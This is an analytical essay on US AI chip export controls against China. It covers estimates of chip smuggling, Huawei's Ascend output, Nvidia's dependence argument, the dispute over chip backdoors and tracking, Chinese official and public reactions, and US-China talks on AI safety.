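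Much of the recent case for denial depends on a forecast about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of 2 December 2026, puts it at the centre of the debate. In its full form, models would build their successors without human help. Anthropic and many supporters of tight controls think this could be months away and that the United States has limited time to use its lead in compute. They add that the country can slow its own development for safety's sake only if China slows down too. Jensen Huang, among others, regards self-improvement as another step in ordinary progress. A lead of a few months could matter a great deal if Anthropic is right, but if Huang is right, a seven-month lead is worth roughly what it is worth today, and the military argument has to rely on evidence like Kondi's, which is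 thin.

### How many chips get through anyway

The controls leak, and several groups have tried to measure how much, usually in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines these by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's, so an H200 counts as one and a B200 as about 2.3.

An early estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 at about 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand (CNAS, 2025). The estimate used a probabilistic model to extrapolate from known cases. At the median, smuggled chips would have made up 10% of the training compute that China acquired that year.

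Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extended the count to the end of 2025 and made two estimates, one from the exporting end of the trade and one from the Chinese end. The first started with alleged cases of diverted or missing chips, which totaled about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted these for allegations that might be false and chips that might not have reached China, then scaled the result up for undiscovered cases, giving a median of about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of grey-market sellers (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by what each might sell in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000 chips) and added an allowance for buyers who bypass these sellers, giving about 700,000.

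The combined estimate has a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, which would be about a third of all the compute in China, and a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The two methods roughly agree, which is reassuring, but they share some cases, and each contains a large guess. Nearly nine-tenths of the alleged diversion comes from two cases, one involving the server maker Supermicro and the other Megaspeed, which denies smuggling. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of diverted chips are detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

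The highest recent figure is from SemiAnalysis, where Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) set out some of the evidence in December in *No Red Flags*. Gigawatts measure electrical power, so converting the figure to a number of chips requires assuming how much power each one uses. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* gives up to 1.5 million chips, which assumes one kilowatt each. If the 1.5 gigawatts also covers cooling and the rest of the server, a recent chip needs closer to two kilowatts and the total falls to about 750,000.

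| Estimate | Period | Median or headline figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk, as given by Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Nanos and colleagues | Published December 2026 | More than 1.5 GW | About 750,000 to 1.5 million chips, depending on the conversion |

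SemiAnalysis gets its figure from a commercial model of the chip supply chain, which outsiders can't fully check. Its public evidence is that China's trade statistics show 75 times as much in server imports from Taiwan as Taiwan's show in server exports to China.

Such mismatches often have innocent causes. China's customs service records the country where goods were made, while Taiwan's records the country it ships them to. If a Taiwanese factory sends a server to Malaysia and a Malaysian company sells it on to China, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia and China records an import from Taiwan. The sale could be legal, because the same customs code covers ordinary servers that need no licence. An H200 made in Taiwan, shipped to the United States and sold to China under a licence would create the same gap. Trade through large ports also causes mismatches. The Council on Foreign Relations'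 analysis of China's trade data noted that goods passing through Hong Kong traditionally pushed American import figures above China's export figures. Importers also tend to include freight and insurance in the value, and goods that leave in December may arrive in January.

Nanos and colleagues acknowledge the main causes and rely more on price. The servers in the Malaysian and Indonesian figures averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, about the price of an eight-chip AI server and far more than that of an ordinary one. These prices are better evidence than the gap itself. But Nanos and colleagues estimate that public trade statistics show only about $11 billion for 2026. At $400,000 each, that is 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips, which need between 0.2 and 0.45 gigawatts. The public data therefore support less than a third of the 1.5 gigawatts, and the rest depends on private sources.

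Malaysia's records are also consistent with chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Juniewicz in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, because legal shipments of Malaysian-made servers through Singapore could also produce it.

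Physical evidence is harder to dismiss. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, notes that a Bangkok company in the Supermicro case reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Those servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of power, when all of Thailand's data centres together had only a few hundred. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reported that researchers had found traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, in Chinese AI models. However, a developer could have rented those chips abroad. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* also included Nvidia's reply that smuggling is "a drop in the bucket".

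Nvidia's phrase is fair relative to its worldwide sales, but not relative to China's supply. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips make up almost half of China's AI compute. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a US agency was still mapping the remote rentals in August, after a Chinese model, Kimi K3, drew attention to the practice.

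But leaky controls can still keep a lot of compute out of China. In 2023 Nvidia said that China and a few other restricted destinations had accounted for 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and a fifth of that would be 4.6 million. ChinaTalk estimated all the compute available to China, including smuggled and rented chips, at 2.7 million H100-equivalents by counting supply and 2.8 million by counting demand. Without controls, Chinese companies might have bought more compute in one year than the total available to China. Beijing might not have let them, and Nvidia might not have had enough to sell, so 4.6 million is closer to a ceiling than a forecast, but even half of that would be a large effect.

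Rhodium Group estimated how far policy could change the ratio of compute in the United States to compute available to Chinese companies. In its looser scenario, Chinese companies can rent chips through large American cloud providers. In the stricter one, the United States enforces the limits on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences.

| Scenario | Ratio in 2027 | Ratio in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows slowly | Ratio in 2030 if it grows quickly |
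|---|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Stricter controls | 12 | 17 | 5 |

In 2027, the ratio depends mostly on how strict the controls are. By 2030, strict controls with fast Chinese growth give the same ratio as loose controls with slow growth, so the value of denying China chips depends increasingly on what Chinese factories can produce.

### What Chinese factories can supply

Huawei leads China's AI chip industry with a line of processors called Ascend. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, compared with 5.9 million chips for Nvidia. Each Ascend is also much weaker. The newest, the Ascend 950, has about half the 8-bit speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's output would come to 880,000 H100-equivalents, or about 14 billion in total processing performance (TPP), which is less than 4% of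 Nvidia's roughly 364 billion.

The mix of chips shows where the trouble lies:

| Chip | Estimated units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | High-bandwidth memory from foreign stockpiles and smuggling |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

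Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the United States restricted it in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smugglers and on two Chinese suppliers, CXMT and the much smaller XMC. Other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba, want the same memory. If Huawei gets three-quarters of CXMT's output and all of XMC's, as Epoch AI assumes for 2026, the rest is enough for only about 70,000 chips like the 950DT. The other designers can also use stockpiled or slower memory, as Huawei does.

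Chipmaking machines impose a limit that changes more slowly. SMIC, the Shanghai company that makes many of Huawei's processors, cannot buy the extreme-ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses to print the finest features. It uses an older type and prints each fine layer in several passes, which takes longer and ruins more chips. TSMC fits about twice as many transistors into the same area, and Epoch AI expects that advantage to last until at least 2030. Epoch AI also expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind Nvidia in single-chip performance for the rest of the decade.

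Software makes the difference larger in practice. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but it couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia.

Some estimates of Chinese production are more optimistic. SemiAnalysis calculated that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend processor dies a year (a die is the bare piece of silicon inside a chip) if it devoted all of its advanced capacity to them, and noted that Huawei was building its own factories. But AI chips also need memory, which Epoch AI considers the tighter limit for now. It estimates that with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output that year. Smuggling ten times as much memory as Huawei could get at home would raise this to only 11%.

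Huawei could also make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. It plans systems of 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. But chips at opposite ends of such a large system share congested connections, and Huawei has not published the measurements that would show how well the system works. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

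Huawei is confident about its chip designs but less so about its supply. In September 2026 it moved the training version of its next chip forward by nine months, while admitting that it could not meet demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). Eric Xu, who heads the company, said that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, as ServerNews reported in *Глава Huawei* (2026). In 2024, Huawei made about 200,000 Ascend chips while Nvidia legally delivered roughly a million chips to China, according to Epoch AI. Huawei has grown a great deal since then, but it overtook Nvidia while the US and Chinese governments were keeping Nvidia out of the market.

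The claim that China can't replace the missing chips looks sound for the next two or three years, but less secure after that. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is under a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but at least four times all the compute that ChinaTalk found China to have. The first comparison may reassure someone who worries about China narrowing the gap, but the second implies that denying it chips would delay its reaching a particular dangerous capability by a few years.

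### Nvidia's argument for keeping China dependent

Nvidia counters that denial defeats its own purpose. Chinese developers who use Nvidia chips write their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and switching is expensive. Sales therefore keep them tied to an American supplier and fund the research that keeps it ahead. Denial forces them to help Huawei improve instead.

This is partly true. DeepSeek's failure with R2 shows how much Chinese developers still depend on Nvidia's software. Epoch AI describes how that dependence could end. Developers who can't get Nvidia chips would run their work on Huawei's Ascend chips and report the faults they find, and Huawei would fix them and learn what future models will need. Castellano argues that the controls give Chinese chipmakers the large, captive market that subsidies never could, and suggests that they might ship nearly 10 million AI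 chips a year by 2030. That projection is investment commentary, and it assumes that the factories and memory will be available.

The problem with the argument in 2026 is that Huawei already sells every chip it can make and is short of memory. If a Chinese company buys an H200 instead of a Huawei chip, another customer will usually buy the Huawei chip. Nvidia's sales would hurt Huawei's production only once Chinese supply began to exceed demand. They could slow Huawei's software development sooner, since the most demanding developers would be the first to go back to CUDA. Beijing has limited that effect by restricting imports and steering companies towards local suppliers even when Washington allows sales, as MERICS describes.

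The point about research funding is weak for a similar reason. Nvidia is also short of high-bandwidth memory, and while the shortage lasts, it will find other buyers for many of the chips it can't sell to China. The loss of Chinese sales would become serious if demand in the rest of the world fell.

Dependence is also useful to Washington only if it can threaten to cut off the supply. Chips already in a Chinese data centre will work for years whatever the United States does, although their owner will eventually want newer ones. Using the threat also weakens it. When BIS stopped H20 sales without warning in April 2025, it gave every Chinese buyer a reason to prefer a supplier that Washington couldn't block.

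Rented chips avoid part of this problem. Patel and colleagues, who support some controls and believe smuggling is widespread, argue for letting Chinese developers use American chips remotely, outside China, because American companies would earn the profits and the US government could monitor the work and cut off access almost at once. They add that American start-ups benefit from the research that Chinese users of these chips publish. They would rather tighten the limits on chipmaking machines. Their argument depends on someone doing the monitoring, and until this year the government didn't know how much compute Chinese companies were renting. A week after they published it, BIS extended its licence requirement to large-scale renting.

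## How the controls are seen in China

The Chinese government regards the chip controls as containment. It believes that they are meant to hold back China's development and that national security is a pretext. The Chinese word for containment, *ezhi*, is also the usual term for American policy towards the Soviet Union in the Cold War. In March 2023 Xi Jinping told a meeting of political advisers that Western countries led by the United States were practising all-round "containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. A year later he warned President Biden by telephone that China would not "sit back and watch" if the United States was determined to contain its high-tech industries.

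American officials describe the controls as much narrower. The Biden administration called its approach "small yard, high fence". CNAS's *Goodbye to Small Yard, High Fence* (2024) explains that the yard holds a few advanced technologies with military uses, the fence consists of trade and investment controls, and ordinary commerce carries on outside. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, answered the Chinese charge directly in April 2023, saying that the measures were tailored and were not a "technology blockade". According to Medill on the Hill's *Sullivan reiterates de-risking instead of decoupling Chinese trade* (2024), he defended them again in October 2024, arguing that it made no sense to sell a rival technology that could give it a military advantage, but that it would also be a mistake to go back to the Cold War, when the two sides hardly traded.

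A refused licence is consistent with both the American and the Chinese account of the controls. If BIS stops Alibaba from buying B200s, American officials can say that they were keeping the chips from the Chinese military and couldn't do so without stopping Alibaba too, while Chinese officials can say that Alibaba was the target. Chinese writers who argue that the controls are meant to contain China therefore look for evidence of intent elsewhere, mostly in American officials' statements and in how far the rules have expanded.

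### The American words and acts that Chinese writers cite

Chinese writers still quote *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022), a speech given three weeks before the first rule. Sullivan said the United States used to think it was enough to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. For "foundational" ones such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible."

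Sullivan's speech supports the view that the controls are meant to contain China. A country that wants the largest possible lead gains as much from slowing its rival as from speeding up itself. Alongside computing, Sullivan named biotechnology and clean energy, which are not mainly military, as fields in which American leadership was a national security imperative. He also praised the export controls on Russia as a tool that could "impose costs on adversaries". But most of the speech concerns things the United States could do for itself and with its allies, such as building chip factories and attracting foreign scientists, and he did not name China in the passage on export controls.

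That November, the state broadcaster CGTN published a reply by Lamb (2022), an Oxford graduate who writes on Chinese politics. It tied the speech to a "Cold War mentality" in American strategy. The reply is better evidence of what Chinese state media chose to publish than of what Chinese scholars think.

Peking University's institute for strategic studies used the same quotation in March 2025, in a digest of foreign think-tank work for Chinese readers. The editor's note told them that the United States was trying to use chip controls to throttle the momentum of China's AI development. The article underneath, though, was an abridged translation of a piece from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Harithas and Schumacher (2025), in *美国政府 2022 年至 2024 年的芯片出口管制* ("US government chip export controls, 2022 to 2024"), wrote that the 2022 rules were meant to strangle China's ambitions in AI and weaken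 its abilities over the long term. Gregory Allen, also then at CSIS, had used even stronger words in October 2022, describing a policy of "strangling with an intent to kill". Chinese scholars did not have to invent the containment reading, because they could translate it. (Something did shift on the way. Sullivan's line about the lead concerned logic and memory chips, and in the digest it concerns "key technologies such as artificial intelligence".)

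The other main piece of evidence is the spread of the rules. Since 2022 BIS has extended them to slower chips, memory, the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies and rented compute. Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, argues that a policy meant for a few critical technologies has come to cover large parts of the chip and computing industries. *Washington moves to block Chinese firms located outside China* (2026), an article on the website of CCPIT, China's official trade-promotion council, reports that when BIS issued its guidance on foreign subsidiaries in May 2026, Chinese experts called it discriminatory and said it would hurt American companies while speeding up China's own progress. Chinese commentators often say both that the controls suppress China and that they help it. Both can be true if the first claim is about the aim and the second about the result,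 but a writer who argues very strongly that the controls help China gives readers less reason to resent the aim.

Harithas and Schumacher say BIS widened the rules mostly to close loopholes. It tightened them in response to Nvidia's redesigned chips and to purchases through foreign subsidiaries. The chipmaker SMIC had connected an advanced factory to an older one with an overhead rail that could carry silicon wafers between them, so a machine sold to the older factory could in effect serve the advanced one. BIS told exporters to check for such connections. A rule with a narrow purpose can need a very wide reach if buyers keep finding ways round it, and Chinese readers could learn this from the same pages of the digest that discussed strangulation.

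Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, then gave Chinese critics a quotation about America's motives for selling chips rather than withholding them. In July 2025, when Washington was promising to let Nvidia sell the H20 again, he said on television, "You want to sell the Chinese enough that their developers get addicted" to American technology, according to Rabello's *Lutnick* (2025), a Bloomberg news brief. He added that the chips on offer were only America's fourth best. "Addicted" was a remarkably bad choice of word because Britain fought its first war with China in 1839 to protect the opium trade, and Chinese schools teach that war as the start of a century of national humiliation.

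Chinese leaders found US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's statements "insulting", according to a Financial Times report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders*. Il Sole 24 Ore's *China against Nvidia's Ai chips after Lutnick's 'offensive' statements*, citing the same report, adds that a group of regulators, including the internet regulator, set out to dissuade Chinese companies from buying the H20. The insult may not have been the only reason, since Tom's Hardware points out that China had been trying to move away from foreign chips for years.

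Lutnick's remark matters for any plan to loosen the controls because it made selling chips look to Beijing like an attempt to keep China behind, as refusing to sell them already had. That view is hard to disprove when both refusals and sales seem to confirm it. In this case, though, Lutnick had announced the motive, so Beijing did not have to infer it.

For advanced AI, the containment reading is mostly right about the effect of the controls and has become more accurate about their aim. BIS still gives military reasons. But the argument about recursive self-improvement, now a major part of the case for the controls in Washington, is an argument for keeping Chinese AI in general behind American AI. Many of its supporters would say so openly and add that the stakes justify it. The reading is much weaker as a claim about China's whole economy. Most chips still go to China without a licence,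 and the January 2026 decision on the H200 would be hard to explain if the US government wanted to stop Chinese development altogether.

### Suspected back doors in Nvidia's chips

Chinese officials also distrust the chips that Washington allows. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20. A backdoor is a hidden way into a device, outside its owner's control. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reported that the regulator also wanted supporting documents. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) linked the summons to concern that someone could track the chips.

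*China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), from the Chinese technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, translates the regulator's notice, which gives two main grounds. American lawmakers had called for exported chips to carry tracking functions, and American AI experts had "revealed" that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. The regulator did not name a flaw that anyone had found in H20.

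In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check the location of advanced chips, to catch smuggling. On 21 July, ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security warned on social media that foreign chips might contain back doors that would let a manufacturer switch on a camera or microphone, and suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese chips and operating systems. Later in July the White House's AI Action Plan also recommended exploring location checks for advanced chips.

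Nvidia denied everything the same evening. It then published a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, aimed at Washington as much as Beijing. The company argued that any built-in way to disable a chip would help hackers. It cited the Clipper chip, a 1993 encryption chip that gave the US government a way in and in which researchers soon found serious flaws. Nvidia accepted optional software that the customer controls, such as performance monitoring tools, but rejected any control built permanently into the chip.

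Some Chinese commentators were not persuaded. One, quoted in Asia Times, suggested that Nvidia might already have added tracking, before Congress had passed any legislation, because its chips contain encrypted areas that users can't inspect. The same commentator cited Zhou Hongyi, who chairs the security company Qihoo 360, for the claim that someone could plant malicious code while a chip is being made, packaged or tested. That is true of any complex chip, including Chinese ones. Zhou has a stake in the issue, because his company sells protection against this kind of threat and has been on the US Entity List since 2020.

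American supporters of the bill say it would not create back doors. *The Chip Security Act*, by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, says the bill "explicitly forbids" them, and quotes a clause under which the law may not be read as requiring a kill switch or a geofence (a limit on where a chip will work). A suspicious lawyer in Beijing would notice that the clause does not forbid these features. It would stop BIS from using this Act to demand a kill switch, but Nvidia could still build one, and another law could still require one.

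Later events added to the suspicion. In August 2025 Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers to see whether they ended up in China. The devices were in the packaging or the servers, not in Nvidia's chips, but Gong (2025), in *Will your next chip come with a tracker?*, a CGTN article, conflated the two and described the bill as a threat to global supply chains. In November 2026 Congressman Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said that Nvidia representatives had privately told him "of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the company put nothing in writing and did not respond to questions. Reporting a chip's location is very different from controlling the chip, and being able to do either does not show that the H20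 does. Still, the Chinese regulator's claim that the technology was mature now looks more plausible.

No public evidence shows a back door in the H20. The timing also suggests that security wasn't the only motive, since the chip had been on sale in China since early 2024 and the summons came just as sales were about to resume. Still, the fear isn't absurd. The US government pushed Huawei's equipment out of telephone networks over a similar fear, that China might use it for spying. It published little proof that China had done so.

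The summons carried small penalties, at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for a company. A formal security review could do far more damage. According to Geopolitechs, after the American memory maker Micron failed one in May 2023, operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying from it, and private companies became wary too. This precedent is a problem for anyone who hopes to sell chips to China and verify where they go, because the location check that would make a sale acceptable to the US government gives Chinese regulators a reason to refuse the chip.

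### Chipmakers and AI developers

Chinese companies talk about the controls differently depending on whether they sell chips or need them. AI developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team often complain about shortages but say little about American motives. Their complaints are good evidence that the controls hurt, but they don't show why Washington imposed them.

Chinese chip designers have gained customers. Cambricon, a Beijing company that makes AI processors, had revenue of 2.9 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, about 44 times as much as a year earlier. Some of that growth came from the general AI boom, and it started from a tiny base. According to MERICS, smaller companies with less urgent needs are moving to Chinese chips, and uncertainty about what Washington or Beijing will allow next helps the Chinese sellers.

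The same rules also restrict the designers' access to their best suppliers. Cambricon can't freely use TSMC's most advanced factories or buy the foreign memory it needs, so it has trouble supplying its protected market. Alibaba and Baidu belong to both groups, because they train large models and also design chips.

Wei Shaojun, the vice chairman of China's semiconductor association, has spoken in favour of importing advanced chips, but in September 2025 he urged Asian countries to stop building their AI on Nvidia's kind of chip because he considered the dependence dangerous. These positions are consistent if the imports are meant to cover the years until Chinese chips are ready, which is roughly what Beijing seems to want.

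### Whether Beijing would want its own chips anyway

People who debate loosening often assume that the controls drove China to build its own chips. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* says China responded to the controls with an "all-out effort" to end its dependence on foreign suppliers. Others argue that Beijing would have pursued self-reliance whatever Washington did.

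China's goal of relying less on foreign chips predates the first US rule on AI chips by at least six years. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014 and made chips a priority in its Made in China 2025 plan the following year. In April 2016 Xi Jinping called dependence on others for core technology the country's greatest hidden danger.

Some of China's push to make its own chips came after US export controls began. In 2015 the US government refused to let Intel sell processors for an upgrade of Tianhe-2, a Chinese supercomputer that was then the world's fastest. A year later a Chinese machine again ranked first, this time with Chinese processors. The refusal had made a replacement for Intel's processors more urgent, but Chinese engineers had already been developing their own for years, so both sides of the argument over whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking can cite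 the case.

Government spending did not change abruptly in 2022 either. The national chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in its first round in 2014, 204 billion in the second in 2019 and 344 billion in the third in 2024. The second round came after Washington had cut off the telecoms company ZTE and restricted Huawei, so American pressure may also explain some of that rise.

The controls probably had their biggest effect on buyers, giving Chinese chipmakers a captive market that subsidies had not. If so, easing the controls would win back some of Nvidia's customers for a while but would not persuade Beijing to give up its goal of self-sufficiency in chips. Beijing's limits on H200 imports in 2026 are consistent with this, but they came after four years of controls, so they don't show what Beijing would have done without the controls.

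### What the surveys found

Opinion surveys suggest that ordinary people in China mostly share the government's view of American motives. The most direct evidence comes from an online survey by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, reported in *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025). The survey had 2,000 valid responses, balanced by sex, age, region and urban or rural residence. When the centre asked which statements about American strategy people agreed with, 78.84% chose "attempting to contain China's development and rise". The centre had also found in 2024 that respondents thought the United States was trying to suppress China's development.

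In two briefs from the Carter Center, an American non-profit organisation, and Emory University, Zeller, Sexton and Liu (2026) cover a later survey of 2,506 adults. *Threat and Opportunity* reports how far people agreed that "the United States poses a threat to China's national security". *Chinese Public Expect to be Treated as Equals in Trade* reports what they wanted Beijing to do about the chip restrictions.

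| Survey | Dates | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for International Security and Strategy | 1–11 July and 5–11 September 2025 | Which statements about US strategy do you agree with? | Contain China's development and rise 78.84%; cooperate for common prosperity 14.88%; compete healthily 12.95% |
| Zeller and colleagues | 27 October 2025 to 1 January 2026 | Is the US a threat to China's national security? | Agree 73%; disagree 14% |
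| Zeller and colleagues | 27 October 2025 to 1 January 2026 | Preferred response to continued US chip restrictions | Restrict rare earths 40%; invest in Chinese chips 35%; bypass through third countries 21%; negotiate 4% |

The Tsinghua figure of 78.84% is less precise than its two decimal places suggest. The three shares add up to more than 100%, so people could evidently agree with more than one statement. And 78.84% of 2,000 is 1,576.8 people, so the percentage must come from a smaller group or a weighted one, and the centre does not state which. The centre also gave news reports to three of the sample's four groups before asking about the United States. People who read negative reports rated the country at 35 out of 100, and people who read neutral ones rated it at 50. Opinions that differ by 15 points depending on what people have just read are not very firm, but the containment answer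 was so common that the reports are unlikely to explain it.

None of these questions was about why the United States restricts chips. The containment question covers American strategy as a whole, including tariffs and Taiwan. When the Tsinghua centre asked what mattered most in relations between the two countries, only 7.65% chose technological competition, while more than half chose trade and economic interests. The share who saw the United States as a threat rose from 61% in a smaller survey in summer 2025 to 73% that winter, after an autumn in which the two governments had fought over tariffs, rare earths and chips. The whole increase therefore can't be attributed to the chip rules.

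The 4% figure for negotiation may understate support for it. The four shares add up to 100%, so people apparently had to pick one response, and someone could favour restricting rare earths now in order to negotiate later. In the same survey, Zeller and colleagues found that 57% expected the two countries to reach a balanced trade agreement and 68% saw common interests with the United States in technological innovation.

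Surveys in China have problems that careful sampling does not remove. Gueorguiev, in *Understanding Hawkishness in Chinese Public Opinion*, points to internet censorship and limits on polling by anyone outside the state. People who get most of their foreign news from state media may repeat what they have read, and some may give the answer that feels safe. In the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, an American-led poll from spring 2025, only 17% of respondents regarded the United States as a friend, so the evidence for the general mood does not come from one university's survey alone. The surveys do not establish whether that mood influences officials. At most, they suggest that Beijing would face little public anger for retaliating.

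### Official reactions in 2026

Chinese officials answered each American step in 2026 in much the same language. In July, senators prepared to attach three bills to the annual defence act: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act, which concerns chipmaking machines. The Chinese embassy in Washington responded by calling on the United States to "stop blocking and hobbling Chinese companies". *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) quotes the embassy's spokesman, Liu Chang, as saying that arbitrary damage to supply chains served nobody. Liu made no specific threat, perhaps because Congress had not passed any of the bills.

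China responded more sharply to the remote-access rule. On 17 November, the day after Washington announced it, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it "typical economic coercion" and accused the United States of suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion": Chinese foreign ministry* (2026). The commerce ministry used more trade-focused language the same day, accusing Washington of overstretching national security and abusing export controls. Its Chinese text, published in 凤凰网's *美国限制远程获取先进半导体，商务部回应* (2026), does not use the word for containment.

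The commerce ministry's statement ends with the hope that the United States will "meet China halfway" (the usual translation of the stock phrase *xiangxiang er xing*) and return to consultation. It also threatens countermeasures if Washington insists on going its own way. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) put the threat in its first paragraph and the call for consultation later, so the English version reads as harsher than the ministry's statement.

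On the Thursday, two days after its loud protest, Beijing put the relationship with Trump first, and Xi received him in Shenzhen with unusual warmth. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) describes a rare airport welcome, a hug and an afternoon of talks that ran into an unplanned lunch. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained.

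One explanation is that Chinese officials do not believe the US has a single plan. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told China Money Network that people in Beijing blame divisions within the administration for the latest rule and regard Trump as their best chance of stopping more rules. American reporting also describes these divisions. *Nvidia* (Stuttaford, 2026) cites accounts of a long disagreement in which the Commerce Department leaned towards leniency, before the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. If Garcia Herrero is right, Chinese officials privately draw a distinction missing from their statements, between Americans who want to contain China and those who want to sell to it, and they see value in good relations with the second group.

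### Cooperation on AI safety

Critics of the controls worry that they make China less willing to work with the United States on the dangers of AI, such as systems that escape human control or help someone build a weapon. The worry is reasonable, because officials can refuse to discuss one subject when they are angry about another. China did this in July 2024, when it suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American weapons sales to Taiwan. Proposals to limit AI for safety can also look like containment to China, because if both countries agreed to stop building larger models tomorrow, the United States would stop with about seven times as much compute.

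Chinese officials have connected the export controls to international efforts to manage AI's risks. In October 2023 Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, China's main statement on how the world should manage AI. The Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* describes it as part of an effort to shape international norms, including norms on risk. The initiative also opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI technology, which clearly refers to export controls. When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI's risks, the Chinese side protested against American restrictions, according to China's foreign ministry.

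But China did attend the Geneva talks. It had signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023, about two weeks after BIS tightened the chip rules. In November 2024, Xi and Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each of these steps followed serious new controls, so the controls did not stop the Chinese government from talking or signing. The controls may have made the government slower or more guarded, and the public record can't show what it would have agreed to without them.

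The latest case fits the pattern. Stan (2026) reported in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* that Xi was calling for cooperation on AI before Trump landed. On 19 November, the day the remote-access rule took effect, the Chinese account of the summit included a promise of more cooperation. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails". It also reports Trump saying that the two had discussed superintelligence without defining it. Pledges are easy to make at a friendly summit, so regular meetings between technical experts or exchanges of information about accidents would be better evidence of cooperation.

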